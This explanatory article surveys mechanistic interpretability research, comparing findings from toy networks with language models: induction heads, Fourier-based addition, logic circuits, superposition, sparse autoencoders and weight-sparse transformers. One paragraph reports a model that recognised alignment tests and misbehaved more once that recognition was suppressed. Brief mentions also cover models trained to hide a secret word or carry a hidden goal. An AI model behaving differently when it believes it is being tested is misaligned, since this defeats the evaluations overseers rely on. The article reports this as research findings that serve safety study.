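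They examined 33 such models, based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as incorrect rules for baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice or to hide a secret word. The researchers ran each model, before and after finetuning, on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the finetuning, and averaged the difference in activations for each of the first five tokens.

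The average differences still revealed the topic. When the researchers translated them into words, the differences for the cake model gave "Culinary". Those for a model that had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences gave "cat" and "kitty". Adding the differences to a model's activations as it wrote made its text resemble the finetuning data.

To measure how much this helps, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well on the general objective and over 30 times better on specific details.

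Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, since all the finetuning texts for a model share a topic. Adding ordinary pretraining texts to the finetuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model learned the intended property less well. This supports their explanation and suggests that a tool could appear much less effective on a model trained on varied data, but it does not show how any particular tool would do.

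### What a pass and a failure are worth

A failure is more informative than a pass, by an amount that depends on how often poor tools pass. Suppose a good tool passes an easy test 95% of the time and a poor one passes 80% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while a failure divides them by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If poor tools passed only 20% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by almost 5.

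Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a tool that fails on it will not work on the largest language models either. The networks are closer to a best case, since each is small and has one task.

However, a tool's failure on a planted network is strong evidence against the tool only if the network has the properties the tool relies on in ordinary models. EAP's circuits matched 26% of answers on one planted network and 59% on another, but over 90% on two of the language-model tasks. Someone who had tested EAP only on those two planted networks would have rejected a method that works reasonably well on some ordinary models. The small gradients in InterpBench networks are one possible reason for the low scores. Lindner and colleagues likewise warn that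 a tool might rely on something that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

Researchers would need evidence that a model with a planted circuit is not easier to interpret than the models they care about before giving much weight to a tool's success on it. They can compare how large and how concentrated the effects of swapping parts are in each model. Unlike comparing how well a tool recovers the true circuit, this does not require knowing the circuit in both models. By that measure, the InterpBench network for choosing between names is still far easier than GPT-2 Small.

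## What has carried over from toy tasks to language models?

A finding can carry over from a toy task to a language model in several ways. The language model may contain the same mechanism, carrying out the same steps with corresponding parts. A concept such as superposition may help researchers predict what the language model does, even if the details differ. Or a tool developed from work on toy models may do something useful in a language model that simpler methods cannot. So far, concepts have the best record, mechanisms have a mixed one, and tools have the weakest.

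### Induction heads

The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, is the clearest example of a mechanism that has carried over from toy tasks to language models. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. In an early layer, one head marks each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" is marked with "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head attends to the word whose mark matches the current word, which is "Lovelace", and makes it more likely as the next word. The induction head depends on the earlier head's output, so the mechanism needs at least two layers.

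*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) described induction heads in two-layer transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. If induction heads matter in general, larger transformers should have them too, and one-layer transformers should not. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) tested this in 34 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model with two or more layers formed induction heads, usually in a short period early in training. During that period, these models, but not the one-layer ones, suddenly became better at using earlier text, measured by how much easier the 500th token was to predict than the 50th.

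Olsson and colleagues could show that the induction heads caused the improvement in small models, but their evidence for large models was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later disabled a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance.

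Induction heads carried over to language models better than the broadest claim about them did. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that these heads might account for most learning from examples within a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with heads that encode which task the examples illustrate. Across twelve models, the task-encoding heads mattered more for learning from a few examples, especially in the larger models. Many of them, however, had started out as induction heads during training.

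Researchers first found induction heads in small transformers trained on ordinary text. They had simplified the network but not the data, so we can infer little from this success about whether findings from Boolean formulas or modular addition would carry over.

### Addition in language models

The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a better test because both its network and its data were artificial. It suggests that a language model might also represent numbers as angles and add them by rotating. But ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a language model also has to track the size of the answer.

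Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, computes sums in two parts after finetuning on addition. The neuron layers mostly estimate the size of the answer, using components that vary slowly with the number. The attention layers mostly determine remainders, such as whether the answer is even, using components with short periods. The finetuned model answered over 99% of new sums correctly. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch used only the slow components and reached about 94%, so the periodic representation came from pretraining on text.

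In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, without finetuning. They described each number from 0 to 99 with nine values: its size, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The next table shows how rotation would add 37 and 25, with angles given as fractions of a full turn.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum | Answers that fit |
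|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | even numbers |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | numbers ending in 2 |
| 100 | 37/100 | 25/100 | 62/100 | 62 and 162 |

As in the toy networks, several periods together are more reliable than one. With a period of 100, 62 and 63 are only a hundredth of a turn apart, but the shorter periods distinguish their last digits, and the number's size distinguishes 62 from 162. Unlike the toy networks, these language models used periods that match decimal notation.

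Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations with the values their nine-part description predicts, and the replacements preserved much of the original effect. This is good evidence for the representation. They did not work out how the neurons multiply the sines and cosines of the two numbers, which is the step where the clock and pizza accounts of toy networks differ.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) reached a different conclusion by examining individual neurons, mainly in Llama-3-8B. It found a small set of important neurons, each of which detects a simple pattern and promotes the answers that go with it. One neuron might respond when the first number lies in a certain range, another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No neuron is reliable alone, but together they accounted for most of the model's accuracy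 on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

The two findings could both be true of the same model. A neuron that computes ReLU(cos(2π(x − 7)/10) − 0.9) outputs 0.1 when the whole number x ends in 7 and 0 otherwise, because the cosine is at most about 0.81 for any other last digit. This neuron is a heuristic detector built from a Fourier feature. A model could therefore store numbers as angles and still determine its answer by adding up the contributions of many such detectors.

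*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum as roughly 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. On this evidence, results from the toy task correctly predicted periodic representations in language models, but not how the models use them.

### Propositional reasoning

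Boolean logic offers a more direct comparison, because *A Implies B* (2024) studied the same problem in pretrained language models and in three-layer transformers trained only on it. A typical prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. After four or six solved examples, the models write a short proof. For this prompt, the proof should begin with A, because A is true and implies C.

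The researchers analyzed the model just before it writes that first word. Changing only the question, from C to E, changes the correct first word from A to D. They swapped activations from the changed version into the original run, one attention head at a time, and looked for heads that moved the answer from A towards D.

In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, 13 of the 672 attention heads stood out, and they formed four groups:

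1. Rule-locating heads use the variable in the question to find the rule that ends with it. One of them put over 85% of its attention on the right place.
2. Mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer will appear.
3. Fact-processing heads use it to find the relevant fact. One put about 60% of its attention there.
4. Decision heads attend to the variable that should begin the proof, with about 80% of the attention of one head.

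The researchers then gave the original question only to chosen heads and held all the other heads at their values for the changed question. A score of 1 means the model favors the right first word as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the answer to the changed question just as strongly.

| Heads that receive the original question | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
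| All except the mover heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |

This shows that the four groups depend on one another, but not that 13 heads solve the problem alone. The other heads still supply everything the two prompts share, including the rules and the facts. The circuit explains how the answer depends on which variable the question names.

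The test for Gemma-2-9B also involves less logic than its name suggests. To make the task easier, the researchers used only the "or" version for this model and Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs about 83% of the time, and Mistral-7B about 70%. To begin a proof for "A or B implies C", a model only needs to find a true premise and copy its name, which requires no truth table. Gemma-2-27B handled both "and" and "or", with 86% accuracy. It had similar groups of heads, along with others that attended to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affected the answer. Some of its fact-processing heads also influenced the output directly, bypassing the decision heads.

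The three-layer transformers solved the task almost perfectly, but differently from the pretrained models. Their attention layers mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the proof, and a simple readout could recover part of the answer after the second layer. The pretrained models did little until they reached the question. The researchers write that the small models had led them to expect less separation between components in the large models than they found on the same Boolean task.

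Depth could explain much of the difference. A transformer's attention heads act once per layer, so a three-layer model cannot perform four attention steps in a row and has to merge some of them. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so it does not need to merge them. Training data could also explain the difference, because the pretrained models had learned from general text rather than from this one task. Training deeper transformers on the task alone, then adding ordinary text to their training data, would separate the two explanations.

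### Superposition in language models

The concept of superposition has carried over, though nobody expects to find the pentagons from Elhage and colleagues' toy model in a language model. A language model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the toy model predicts that features will share dimensions and interfere, and it can also predict how much.

If a model stores many features as random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m, so doubling the model's width, m, should halve the interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and found that its loss fell in inverse proportion to width when it stored nearly all of its features in superposition. In four families of openly available language models, they found that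 the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as the width to the power −0.9. Doubling the width therefore cuts that part to about 54% of its earlier value, close to the predicted 50%.

This is a rare case of a quantitative prediction about language models that came from a toy model. It is still weak evidence that interference causes the loss, because developers usually make a model deeper and train it on more data when they make it wider, and those changes may account for part of the trend. The multitask parity networks of Michaud and colleagues also produce power laws, but for an unrelated reason.

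Work on DNF formulas tested a related prediction by intervening. Kong and colleagues reduced competition between clauses by splitting neurons. If the same competition limits other networks, splitting neurons should help them too, especially where neurons are scarce.

Kong and colleagues tested neuron splitting on image classifiers. For FashionMNIST, the classifier received small, raw images of clothing. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs, it received the output of CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images into lists of numbers. Splitting improved accuracy on all three datasets, and the relative gain was largest in the narrowest networks, where accuracy sometimes doubled. On CIFAR-100, a 32-neuron network whose neurons were each split into four matched an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights. Splitting also helped when the classifier was trained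 together with the image network that feeds into it.

Relative gains exaggerate this pattern somewhat because narrow networks start with lower accuracy. A ten-point increase is a relative gain of half when accuracy starts at 20%, but only an eighth when it starts at 80%. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues raised the number of image classes along with the width, and the gains shrank much less than they did with a fixed number of classes, which fits the idea that the ratio of features to neurons matters. But adding classes also makes the task harder and lowers the starting accuracy, which again inflates relative gains.

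A control experiment gives better evidence for the explanation based on collisions. Networks with the same number of additional neurons and the same number of non-zero weights, but with inputs that overlapped between the parts of a neuron, generally did worse than the split networks. As the explanation predicts, keeping the inputs apart mattered, not just adding neurons.

The advantage of splitting by clause did not carry over. For images, Kong and colleagues grouped inputs with similar weights into the neurons, and this worked no better than random splitting. They suspect their grouping missed the real features.

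None of these networks is a language model. The largest classifier had five layers, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Their results show that a concept from Boolean toy tasks can predict an improvement in accuracy on realistic data, which is one step towards language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool that grew out of the idea of superposition. If a list of activations a is a sum of a few feature directions, a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, may be able to recover those features. It computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Wa + b), then reconstructs a as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with the entries of f as weights. It is trained to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active entries in f small. In the ideal case, each entry of f represents one feature.

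*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to separate the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into about 4,000 features, many of which people could understand. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images, and raising its activity made the model mention the bridge constantly.

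Researchers later tested whether the features were useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results on unlearning were similarly poor.

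Others found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines across 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of steering two Gemma models towards chosen concepts. Prompting worked better than any method that changed the models' activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

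An Anthropic safety test shows the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

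The assumptions behind sparse autoencoders may also be incomplete. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with substantial error. Larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error contains more than interference between known features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones on a standard automatic measure of how well people could understand them. An understandable feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned it or uses it. Similarly, finding x1 AND x2 with a readout is poor evidence that a network learned to compute it, because a readout can also find it in an untrained layer.

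Sparse autoencoders have been more successful at finding things that nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind credits them and closely related methods with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and discovering that models plan ahead. The team recommends using them for exploration, and building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. It still considers them useful, but it cut back its research on them because the benefits did not justify the effort the field was investing.

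These results count against using sparse autoencoders to find features. They are weaker evidence against superposition itself, because a network can store features in overlapping directions even if sparse autoencoders are not the best way to find them.

### Simplifying the network instead of the task

Toy tasks make networks easier to explain by making the data artificial. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a way to keep the data realistic. OpenAI trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code but forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to a few dozen others instead of thousands. In Liu's terms, this is a simplified network on complex data, the same combination that led to the discovery of induction heads.

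To measure how easy the models were to explain, the researchers hand-picked a set of simple tasks and, for each one, removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. At a fixed size, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, so a larger and sparser model could be both more capable and easier to explain. In the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

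One task was to close a string in Python with the right kind of quotation mark, because a string that opens with a single quote must also end with one. The circuit in one sparse model works as follows:

1. The model records single quotes in one channel and double quotes in another. A channel here is one of the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer.
2. Two neurons in the first neuron layer combine these channels. One detects any quotation mark, and the other tells the two kinds apart.
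3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit uses five channels, two neurons, and two channels within one attention head. It still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. Researchers can therefore read it almost as easily as a network trained on a Boolean formula, although the model learned it from real code.

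OpenAI has only partly explained how models do other, harder tasks, though its explanations do predict what the model will do. For example, to work out the type of a variable called "current", a model copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then uses a second attention step to copy the type to a later use of the name.

The researchers chose the tasks, so the small circuits do not represent everything in the model. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025, that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to understand than the ones in these circuits. The approach partly answers the objection that toy data are artificial, but not the objection that researchers choose convenient behaviours.

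The other obstacle is compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, according to an estimate in the accompanying paper. OpenAI is considering more efficient training methods and ways to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models. Extracting circuits would matter more for safety, since fully understanding a sparse model doesn't allow certain conclusions about a different model that people actually use.

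### The dispute over toy models

Critics of toy models, including the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, argue that toy problems are fundamentally easier than real ones, as well as smaller. A researcher can write a short program that solves a toy task and use it to guess what the network does. People train neural networks for problems where nobody can write such a program, so a toy experiment leaves out the hardest part, coming up with the right explanation. The critics also say that years of work on small circuits have produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

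The point about tools is well supported, but the point about guessing is only partly right. Researchers knew how to add numbers modulo 113 but did not guess the rotation algorithm in advance, and they have given several rival accounts of networks that combine rearrangements. ARC can write a one-line program to find the second-largest number but still cannot explain its 432-weight network for that task. Knowing the task helps less than the objection assumes, but it still helps a great deal. For example, researchers could sort the weight tables for DNF formulas because they knew which variables belonged together.

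Neel Nanda, who led the work on grokking and modular addition, now argues for working on real models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measures progress on a concrete task with current models. It tries simple methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and develops complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

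For open-ended work, the team recommends settings that resemble future systems in several ways. It excludes toy models, GPT-2 Small and models specially trained to misbehave, because they are so far from the most capable models that a study may end up explaining "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team accepts that such work can be excellent, but asks for a more convincing link to a practical goal.

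It also gives technical reasons for doubting complete explanations. When researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts often compensate, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation of a single prediction covers only a small part of what they do.

The team concedes that curiosity-driven science might produce the most important breakthroughs, and says that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It also concedes that superposition, both in storage and in computation, has stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network. Researchers have relied on toy settings most heavily when studying these two forms of superposition.

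In his essay, Gao defends complete understanding as a goal. He argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working when models change. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. He compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, while printing a few values reveals them one at a time.

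Gao also argues that the field has made measurable progress. The circuit published in 2022 for choosing between two names in GPT-2 Small had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neuron layers. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours he considers roughly as complex. The comparison favours the sparse models because they were trained to be easy to explain, while GPT-2 Small was not. Gao grants this but expects the techniques can be extended to existing models.

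He argues for studying small models because each one may make the next easier to understand. Fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that researchers could use to study GPT-2 more efficiently. Induction heads are an encouraging example, but the patterns that researchers found in the three-layer logic models were misleading about larger models.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable even in principle, arguing that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to take in all of its detail to rule out hidden structure elsewhere. If researchers settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter sees little difference between their work and the pragmatic kind.

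The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that small networks should come first. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who fully understood a language model should also be able to explain how a network finds the second-largest number. If researchers cannot yet explain this for a network with a few hundred weights, they are unlikely to manage it for one with billions. This is a strong argument against expecting complete explanations of language models soon. It gives less support to studying toy tasks when the goal is not a complete explanation, and it does not show that understanding small networks would lead to understanding large ones. ARC's results for wide random networks suggest that some large networks need different methods.

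Kong and colleagues make a more modest claim for Boolean tasks. They argue that researchers can use their small networks to study exactly how crowding affects accuracy, and that the results can guide the design of other networks. Their experiment comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's proposed standard, which is that researchers should confirm an insight with a prediction that does not depend on interpretability's own concepts. The prediction that splitting the neurons will raise accuracy on photographs is of this kind. A fair next test would be to repeat the experiment on a transformer language model, measuring its loss instead of accuracy on photographs.
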